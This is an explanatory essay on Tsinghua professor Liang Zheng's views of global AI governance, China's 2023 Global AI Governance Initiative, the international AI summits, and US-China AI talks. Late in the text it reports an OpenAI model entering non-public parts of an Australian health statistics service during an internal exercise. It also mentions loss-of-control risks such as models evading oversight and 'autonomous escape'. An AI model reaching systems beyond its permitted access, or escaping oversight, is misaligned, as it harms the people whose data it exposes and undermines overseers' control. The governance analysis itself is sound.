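# Liang Zheng on international AI governance, the UN and China's Global AI Governance Initiative

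## Who is Liang Zheng, and what does China's Global AI Governance Initiative propose?

Liang Zheng is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the rules, standards and institutions through which countries try to manage a technology that crosses borders. He argues that countries should make those rules within the United Nations, with full participation by China and the developing world. He presents China's approach, including its Global AI Governance Initiative, as a model. The Chinese government issued the Initiative, a statement of principles, in October 2023.

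### Liang and his institute

Liang earned a doctorate in economics at Nankai University in 2003 and spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2012 as a Fulbright scholar. His official profile, *LIANG Zheng*, from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), lists him as vice dean of the institute, professor in the university's School of Public Policy and Management, and deputy director of its China Institute for Science and Technology Policy. His school's repost of his interview with the state broadcaster CGTN (2024) says he also directs an AI governance research centre. Press reports are less reliable. For instance, Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* lists him as director of I-AIIG, a post that Xue Lan holds.

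Most of his listed research concerns innovation policy, the globalisation of research, intellectual property and technical standards. From 2015 to 2018 he was a member of an expert group for the Sino-US Innovation Dialogue, and Georgetown University's *Liang Zheng* lists him as a member of a US-China faculty group on business and trade. So he came to AI from economics and trade rather than computer science or arms control.

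Tsinghua approved I-AIIG's creation in April 2020. Its stated aims include research and "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance, and it has close ties to the government. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, and KeAi's *Lan Xue* lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet.

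The institute also has ties to the UN, and Liang handles some of them, so he has a professional stake in the UN role he recommends. United Nations University (2026), the UN's academic arm, announced in April 2026 a research hub at I-AIIG, coordinated by Liang and Jaimee Stuart of the university's Macau institute. The plans include joint studies of AI risk monitoring, a dual master's degree and training for policymakers. In July 2026 I-AIIG co-hosted a side event in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In November 2025 UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave the institute a prize for research on AI ethics; the Government of Uzbekistan's *The laureates of the UNESCO–Uzbekistan Beruniy International Prize were announced in Samarkand* (2025) lists Xue, Liang and their colleague Xiao Qian.

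### A record made mostly in state media

Liang's statements in English on global governance are few and mostly short. The main ones are the 2024 CGTN interview, a February 2025 opinion article in China Daily, interview excerpts in the same paper that September on China's plan for international cooperation in applying AI, and a CGTN clip of under two minutes that October. In 2026 he spoke at the launch of a statement by Chinese scientific societies, gave a keynote at an online conference and gave a lecture on AI ethics for a student competition.

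CGTN and China Daily belong to the Chinese state and publish for readers abroad. Their editors choose the questions and the excerpts, and a guest is unlikely to fault government policy in either place. Liang's failure to criticise Beijing there is thus poor evidence of what he thinks. The packaging can also run ahead of him. CGTN's *Expert* (2025) carries a headline calling China's Global Governance Initiative "key" to inclusive AI governance; the words it quotes from Liang credit that initiative with "helpful ideas and guidelines". (The Global Governance Initiative is Xi Jinping's 2025 proposal on world affairs in general, a different document from the one on AI.)

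Liang shares much of his language with Chinese officials and other Chinese scholars, and when he repeats their positions, he adds little independent support for them. At the April 2026 launch, he said that China had consistently placed equal emphasis on development and security. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used the same formula five months later and called the UN the main channel for AI governance. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) reports that Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a similar case that month in another state newspaper, arguing against Western technology monopolies and for rules centred on the UN.

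They are still evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures as signs of a willingness to coordinate going back to at least 2017 (MIRI, 2026).

Liang's explanations are more distinctive than his endorsements. In the 2024 interview, he told companies that complain about regulation that their own development would be riskier without a "red line". He also compared instructing an AI system that people do not understand to talking to a monkey, which people can only put in a zoo or restrain by force.

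### The eleven clauses

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach"), a 2024 draft report by I-AIIG and Alibaba, gives that date. The English version of the initiative is dated 20 October. China (2025) submitted it again, with the Chinese original, to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

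After a preamble on balancing development and security come eleven unnumbered clauses. None names a country, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Clause | What China proposes | Whom or what it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI that puts people first and helps with sustainable development, climate and biodiversity | All states |
| 2 | Respect for the sovereignty and laws of countries that receive AI products; no manipulation of their public opinion | Exporters of AI, in 2023 chiefly American firms |
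| 3 | AI for good; joint action against terrorist and criminal use; military caution | A shared risk |
| 4 | Equal rights to develop AI; open-source sharing; no exclusive groups or supply barriers | The United States and its allies |
| 5 | Testing by level of risk; AI that people can trace and control | A shared risk |
| 6 | Privacy and data security | A shared risk |
| 7 | No bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | A shared risk |
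| 8 | Ethics review and clear accountability | A shared risk |
| 9 | Wide participation, decisions by consensus, gradual progress | The way states negotiate |
| 10 | Technology that guards against AI risks, including AI itself | A shared risk |
| 11 | A stronger voice and aid for developing countries; UN talks on an international institution | Richer states and the UN |

In the fourth and most pointed clause, China asserts that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines", exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls imposed without UN approval. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi spoke. The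 Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, on the Foreign Ministry's site, is harsher than the English translation. It twice applies the word "maliciously" to those who obstruct other countries' AI or cut the supply chain, and the translation omits the word both times.

The clause on sovereignty is also softer in the English translation. The Chinese version opposes exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate opinion or interfere abroad, which implicitly targets whichever country is ahead. It also requires suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of the receiving country's law, a phrase missing from the English. This commitment binds China as well, since Chinese companies export AI. But the clause protects each country's "social systems and social order" along with its voters, and a government that censors speech could invoke it against a foreign chatbot that discusses censored subjects.

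Most of the rest, such as opposition to terrorist use of AI and data theft, would cause little argument in Washington or Brussels. The clause on testing matters most for safety, because in it China asks developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable and to keep AI always under human control. But the clause doesn't list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold at which a developer must stop, or provide for an inspector. China also asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI. This request covers China itself but doesn't rule out any weapons.

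China seeks equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries in the final clause, and assistance for those that lag behind. The sentence on the UN is cautious, since China supports *discussions* on establishing an international institution to govern AI but does not propose one or say what powers it would have.

### "Eastern wisdom"

Liang is closely associated with the initiative but says little about its contents. In *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, Liang (2025) mentions it once, as an example of the programmes that China has proposed. He first complains about closed Western groupings, weak capacity in developing countries and competing sets of rules, then turns to China's approach. He writes that China's contribution is more than theoretical and reflects "Eastern wisdom" that can make AI governance open, fair and effective.

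He does not define the phrase, but follows it with a list of positions: that AI governance is a field for cooperation rather than competition, that it belongs within the UN framework, and that "failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity". The last is the most substantial, since it treats a country's lack of AI as no less a danger than AI going wrong. It is doubtful whether any of this is specifically Eastern. Human control, privacy and non-discrimination are standard in Western statements of AI principles, and the European Union also grades AI systems by risk. The I-AIIG and Alibaba draft concedes that the various positions on governing advanced AI are nearly interchangeable in their wording. The emphasis on sovereignty and on equality between social systems is more characteristic of China, but it seems better described as a long-standing diplomatic position than as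 "wisdom".

Liang's phrase "open, fair and effective" comes from the initiative's preamble, which calls on countries to build mechanisms that are 开放、公正、有效. The official English translation renders the last word as "efficient". Liang presents this goal as something China's contribution can bring about.

The Initiative's clauses give Liang some support on openness. China welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to take part in governance alongside governments, and calls for AI technology to be made available under open-source terms. The clauses also support him on fairness in principle, with equal rules and more representation for developing countries, but they include no formula for votes or seats and no sum of money. Their support is weakest on effectiveness. They set no deadline, verification or penalty, and the ninth clause combines consensus with a gradual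 approach and "full respect" for differences between national policies. A state that disliked a safety rule could hold it up on any of those grounds. In Liang's defence, declarations of principles seldom contain enforcement machinery, and the consensus that slows a rule down may also persuade more countries to keep it. That is a reason for patience, but Liang himself writes that AI could outpace regulation with catastrophic consequences.

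### The draft report with Alibaba

I-AIIG produced the 2024 draft, which is about twenty pages long, with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The credits on its closing pages list Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming of Alibaba and Sheng Shuyang and Wang Jingyu of I-AIIG as authors. Liang and Xiao Qian appear separately under 审核 ("review"), so the credits show that Liang checked the text but don't show that its arguments are his own.

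Some of the draft's wording still appears under Liang's name. The draft describes not developing as the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk, and Liang used almost the same line in China Daily the following February. The draft also recommends an open dialogue platform and an inclusive governance mechanism within the UN framework, both of which Liang's article presents as things China advocates. Advice from a university and a company may have become a description of national policy, or both passages may draw on official language that was already in circulation. The overlap is a reason to be careful when attributing these positions.

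The draft goes further than Liang's own article in asking governments to be patient. It warns that regulators may mistake possible risks for present ones and so hold back the industry. Alibaba, which sells AI models and the computing power to run them, has an obvious interest in that advice, and the draft includes a box praising the company's products. The draft also acknowledges, more frankly than state media tend to, that China trails the United States in top talent, basic algorithms, training data and computing power.

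### Liang in April 2026

On 13 April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific societies issued their own initiative. The China Association for Science and Technology organised the drafting. The initiative repeats much of the government's 2023 document but goes further in places. The full text, in NetEase's *《全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议》正式发布*, lists loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" among potential systemic risks, whereas in 2023 the government mentioned only keeping AI under human control. The societies also want to "advance the process" of establishing a UN institution, rather than just support discussing it.

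According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), several Chinese scientific groups had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference in late March, after it cited a US sanctions list in barring certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers. The ban gave the societies a recent, concrete reason to object to "academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles".

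Xinhua reports that Liang said at the launch that scientific societies have a responsibility to build consensus, define boundaries and offer solutions. Digital Watch, a news service on digital policy, reports him saying that governance is falling behind the technology, the gap in capability between countries is widening, and broad agreement is difficult to reach. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* lists him among the experts "involved", but none of these reports credits him with drafting the initiative.

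Four days later he gave the keynote at an online conference on AI and China's global influence, which I-AIIG held with a Barcelona institute of international studies. According to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026), he called for a "dynamic balance" between development and risk prevention, and for more dialogue between China and Europe on standards, naming self-driving vehicles and healthcare as promising fields. He said that sharing AI models openly can spread innovation and encourage collaboration, but that it requires stronger governance capacities. The 2023 initiative calls for open-source AI without any such condition, though the countries it is mainly meant to help often have the least capacity to test the models they download.

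## What does Liang say stands in the way of global cooperation?

Liang names three obstacles in his February 2025 China Daily article. Western countries have formed "exclusive circles" for ideological reasons, limiting who may take part in discussions of AI governance. Many countries in the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific) lack infrastructure, technical resources and trained people. Governance is also fragmented, with countries competing for influence over standards.

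Liang says closed talks are less effective because many countries cannot contribute to them, and that they erode the trust a worldwide agreement would need. In his view, countries short of computing power and engineers are more exposed to the social and economic disruption that AI brings, and risk being left behind. He also says competition over standards hampers cooperation and weakens the global framework. The article doesn't name any closed group, excluded country or pair of conflicting standards.

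In the 2024 CGTN interview, Liang linked two of these problems. He said the United States and some Western countries were excluding others from AI development "in the name of so-called security and value", and that this exclusion created a high risk of fragmentation. The 2025 article instead attributes competition over standards to "countries" in general, which could include China.

The shortage of resources in the Global South is the easiest of the three to document. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States owns roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China owns 15%. The rest of the world, including Europe, has about 10%. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also describes chips and AI capability as concentrated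 mainly in those two countries. China has far less computing power than the United States, but it is still on the well-supplied side of the divide that Liang describes.

### Two obstacles that blame nobody

In October 2025 Liang gave CGTN a milder list of obstacles to global AI governance, naming diverging national interests and high uncertainty from rapid technological change. Neither is the fault of one side, since China has its own interests and every regulator struggles with the speed of the technology. His Tsinghua colleague Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had been much blunter that February. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) accused the United States of "poisoning the atmosphere" by trying to block China's technological progress.

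Good evidence supports both October obstacles. The UN collected over 1,500 written submissions before it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to use and regulate AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of control are lagging. It warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

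On CGTN, Liang suggested Xi's broader Global Governance Initiative as a remedy. Liang said that it encourages inclusiveness and balance in policymaking, and could help build a system "not about winners or losers, but about tackling shared challenges together". Inclusiveness might ease a conflict of interests if states that feel heard are readier to compromise. It seems less likely to help with uncertainty, because bringing more governments into a negotiation usually slows it down while the technology keeps developing.

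### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits that began in 2023 are the best test of the charge of exclusion. Liang himself counts the first two, in Britain and South Korea, as signs of a growing international consensus.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over the objections of his predecessor, Liz Truss. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reports that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, on the risks of advanced AI, with 27 other governments and the European Union. Four months later, Liang told CGTN that the British summit "must involve China", although China had already taken part.

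The second day was more awkward. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) reported that Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said like-minded countries would work together in some sessions and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Britain left China off its list of participants for that day's senior meeting and out of the group photograph. But Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that China's science ministry then announced that Wu had attended the meeting, so Britain apparently let China take part but didn't want to publicise it.

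Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted a Chinese security scholar who called the like-minded countries a "small circle" of core American allies. That description doesn't fit the whole summit, which also included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda (*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, 2023). Still, only about thirty countries attended, so most developing countries were absent.

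The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 supports Liang's argument better. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, reports that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which came out of the leaders' meeting. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on thresholds for "severe risk", which includes models finding ways to evade human oversight. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended but did not join the agreement. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, so the agreement was not limited to Western countries.

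It matters for Liang's argument whether China declined to sign or never had the chance, and a list of signatories doesn't show which happened. China does sometimes decline. It opted out of the final "blueprint" at a separate summit on military AI in Seoul that September, probably for strategic reasons, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

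The third summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, four days after Liang's article appeared, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. This time China signed, while the United States and Britain refused.

Part of this supports Liang. The Americans reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, and Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not work with authoritarian regimes that "weaponize AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda". Liang complains about ideological lines of this kind. But the Paris meeting fits poorly with his picture of a West that closes its doors. A Western government hosted it and signed the declaration alongside China, and nobody shut out the two countries that didn't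 sign. The British objection was nearly the opposite of the American one: the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. "Diverging national interests", the obstacle Liang named eight months later, explains Paris better than "exclusive circles" does.

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. TIME described China as "all but absent", but both China and the United States endorsed the final declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 endorsing countries, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) later reported 89, including every member of the G7 group of rich democracies. The declaration contained no concrete commitments. Switzerland will host the next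 summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

Liang claims that closing discussions makes them less effective, but the summits give this little support. The ministers in Seoul took on a specific technical task, the 61 signatories in Paris agreed to comparatively few concrete actions, and the New Delhi declaration, which had the most signatories, required the least of them. The number of signatories can't fully explain this, since the hosts' interest had also shifted from safety to investment and the US government had changed. But getting everyone to sign seems to have meant asking for less, a tradeoff Liang doesn't discuss.

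### The groups China is not in

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a clearer case of exclusion than any of the summits. The institutes are government-backed bodies that work to reduce the risks of AI, in some cases by testing advanced models. The US government convened the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Less than three months later, Liang praised five of these members, the American, Canadian, British, Singaporean and Japanese institutes, for fostering international coordination. He listed them as progress, though the network is probably the best example he could have given of an exclusive circle.

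China had no official national institute to send at the time. It launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, and Liang's own institute, I-AIIG, co-hosted the launch. Fu called it equivalent to other countries' institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it was a looser grouping of existing organisations, meant mainly to represent China abroad, and that it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff. The association doesn't test models itself, though some of its member organisations do.

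Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in working with the association. US policymakers worry that technical cooperation could improve Chinese capabilities with military uses, and the government has put one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. Other countries in the network have been more flexible. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy on attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Chinese scientists also helped to oversee the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after Bletchley, and the Chinese company Zhipu signed the safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul.

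China is not a member of the G7. At the group's June 2026 summit in France, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set international rules, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two of its models, so allies also had reason to worry about exclusion. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories founded in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

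### The case for keeping China out, and the reply

Liang dismisses Western worries as "so-called security" without answering them, though some are specific. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that Britain barred Huawei from its 5G network because of the company's links to the Chinese government. Britain and its allies also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. People at an AI safety meeting may need to discuss how to break a model's safeguards or how well it can write an attack on a computer network, and a government won't readily share that information with a state it accuses of hacking.

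Others object on grounds of values. Truss wanted Britain to work with its allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher whom Henshall interviewed, pointed out that China uses its advanced computer vision research for surveillance at home, which may go against the values in agreements it has signed.

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, doubted that cooperation would work even on narrow issues. He told Henshall that American diplomats try to keep shared problems separate from the rivalry, but find that China "chronically subordinates" them to its manoeuvring against the United States. His main example was climate change. Liang draws the opposite conclusion from the same example. He told CGTN that AI is like climate change and that "you can't solve this problem without China". Both could be right, because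 a country whose help is essential has leverage and may well use it.

Supporters of engaging China reply that a safety agreement doesn't protect anyone from developers outside it. If a laboratory outside the agreement loses control of a system, or releases one that helps terrorists make a pathogen, the signatories suffer too. Sunak argued before the Bletchley summit that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Western researchers such as Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, thought the summit might be a "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between Britain and China. The case for engaging China has since grown stronger. In 2023 China's best-known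 chatbot, Baidu's ErnieBot, lagged behind ChatGPT, but by mid-2025 Singer and colleagues judged that DeepSeek-R1 had confirmed that China's most advanced AI was globally competitive.

The security worries justify keeping China out of certain meetings, such as those where officials compare weaknesses in models, but not out of an agreement on which risks are unacceptable, because nothing in such a text is secret. By that standard, Bletchley handled China's participation roughly right, but excluding China from the leaders' session in Seoul is harder to defend.

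### Do Chinese-led forums add to the fragmentation?

In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Beijing invited every country to join, which sets WAICO apart from the G7 and the network of safety institutes. But no Western country signed and few African ones did, according to participants in a policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Several participants feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would encourage people to see AI governance as divided between two blocs.

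Liang defines fragmentation as countries competing to influence standards and governance. A new Shanghai-based organisation that China proposed fits that description at least as well as anything the West has set up. In China's defence, having several forums isn't harmful in itself. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall in 2023 that it was good to have "multiple irons in the fire". One speaker at the 2026 dialogue thought the UN could coordinate the institutions that already exist.

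Incompatible rules would cause the damage. WAICO is too new to have produced any, but participants in the dialogue thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Several firms already mix American and Chinese models, and they would be among the first harmed by such a split.

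## Could China and the United States agree on AI as Cold War rivals did on nuclear arms?

Liang thinks they could. In the interview that CGTN published on 3 March 2024, he pointed out that Cold War rivals reached agreements on nuclear arms control, and asked why countries can't "do the same with possible threats of AI". The question was partly a reproach, because he had just criticised the United States and its allies for excluding others.

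### The argument from the black box

The threat Liang has in mind is loss of control, which he calls "uncontrollable risk". He told CGTN that a large AI model is a "black box", because people can't trace the causes of its behaviour. Such models also develop "emergent" abilities that their makers did not intend and that, he said, science could not yet explain. He concludes that a model may act against human beings.

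He doubts that people could solve this by telling the system what is good for them, and his image of a monkey in a zoo is an argument for firm limits rather than trust in a model's good intentions. But a zoo can hold a monkey because the keepers are cleverer than it is. If AI became more capable than people, the restrictions people designed might not hold.

The black box problem alone doesn't explain why countries need a treaty, because each government could restrict its own models. Liang says only that "common risks" need common rules. The unstated reasons are presumably that an uncontrolled system could do damage across borders, and that a government afraid of falling behind may skip precautions unless its rival takes them too.

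He also compares AI with climate change, but to argue that China is indispensable, including to any special agency for regulating AI. The climate comparison fits the economics of AI better than the nuclear one, since emissions come from ordinary business and cutting them costs money. But it is a less hopeful precedent, because under the 2015 Paris Agreement countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

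### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The United States and the Soviet Union began with small steps. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to war, they set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They didn't cap their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

Fear drove the nuclear agreements. Both governments knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. Leaders do express alarm about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warning in 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, notes that the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 have found security flaws that experts had missed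 for decades, and expects Chinese models to match them soon. But the two countries have somewhat different fears. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, talks mostly about people misusing AI, including to attack American banks, while Liang worries about the AI system itself.

The number of actors is not a major obstacle, because the United States and China own most of the world's AI computing power and an agreement between them could cover most frontier development. Released models are harder to control than missiles, since a company that publishes a model for download can't choose who uses it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that Bessent said in May 2026 that talks would aim to halt the spread of powerful models to non-state actors. That aim is closer to the 1968 treaty against the spread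 of nuclear weapons than to a deal between two rivals, and it is hard to reconcile with the open-source sharing that China promotes in its 2023 initiative.

Any limit on AI is expensive because companies sell AI, unlike nuclear warheads, to customers such as hospitals and banks. A model that can repair software can usually also find ways to break into it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views aisafetychina summarises, wants cooperation on high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and autonomous systems, but warns against using "AI security" to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

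The biggest difference between nuclear arms and AI is verification. The Cold War rivals mostly agreed to limits they could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the 1972 limits covered launchers that satellites could count. Satellites cannot show what an AI model can do or whether a laboratory has secretly trained a more dangerous one. Inspectors could count chips and data centres more easily, but the same chips also run harmless services. A government could at least roughly verify a limit on very large data centres long before it could verify a promise not to develop a particular ability.

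Liang passes over another difficulty, which is that China took no part in the US-Soviet agreements he cites and still avoids similar ones. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. The three presidents declared in November 2026 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but did not commit to cutting their arsenals. China could object to a cap on AI for the same reason. It has far less computing power than the United States, so a freeze at today's levels would preserve the American lead. Washington, in turn, is unlikely to accept a limit that lets China catch up.

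Zheng Yongnian, a prominent Chinese political scientist, drew the same parallel as Liang, but as a warning. In an interview that Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian* summarises, he hoped the AI dialogue would not become a new "nuclear weapons negotiation" and called for a different approach. His concern is reasonable, because arms negotiators spend years counting what the other side could use against them, which is a poor way to start talks on a technology that both countries also want for medicine and industry. But limits and inspections are the part of the Cold War record that makes Liang's comparison attractive, and talks that dropped them altogether would lose that benefit.

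### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official China-US talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, ten weeks after Liang's interview. They followed a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden near San Francisco the previous November. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from Singapore, describes a meeting of mid-level officials with low expectations. China's official account, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), calls the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive". Geopolitechs read the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary and found "very limited consensus" and no agreement.

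Six months later, Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This was a real change in China's position. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that China had previously refused such a commitment, and that the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which China stayed out of, contained a similar pledge. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), calls the agreement a "clear red line" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, but concedes that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to develop detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks, and to bring in other nuclear powers. Without such methods, it is hard to tell what would cross the red line, since software could filter the warnings and recommend a response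 while an officer still gives the order.

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for about two years. aisafetychina credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the nuclear agreement, while the Carnegie Endowment says the dialogue "failed to deliver meaningful progress". The presidents made the nuclear agreement, so it is weak evidence of what the officials in Geneva achieved.

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as China's Foreign Ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China,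 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within the trade consultations; diplomats had led the earlier meeting in Geneva. Putting AI on the same agenda as tariffs gives the negotiators more to bargain with, but it also means that a trade dispute could stop the safety talks.

Through the September talks and Xi's visit to the White House that week, the two countries established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to that term. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

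The incident channel is the closest parallel so far to a Cold War agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared it to the "red telephone". Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, had warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A quick call might prevent that mistake, but neither government has announced what counts as an incident or who would answer the call.

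A recent case shows why the definition matters. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model reached patients' records. This looks like a small example of what Liang fears, but it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing.

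The next exchange was due in November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent had described the Shenzhen meeting as a way to advance the dialogue. No separate round had been reported by early December.

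AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying that the two governments had agreed to keep a human involved in any decision to start a "major military operation". This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but the word "major" could exclude smaller strikes, and a human could be "involved" just by approving whatever the software suggests. The account also comes mainly from the American side. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi asking that AI always remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

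Washington has also limited how far the talks can go. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Liang wants global governance, which even successful talks between the two countries may not lead to.

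### Chips and mistrust

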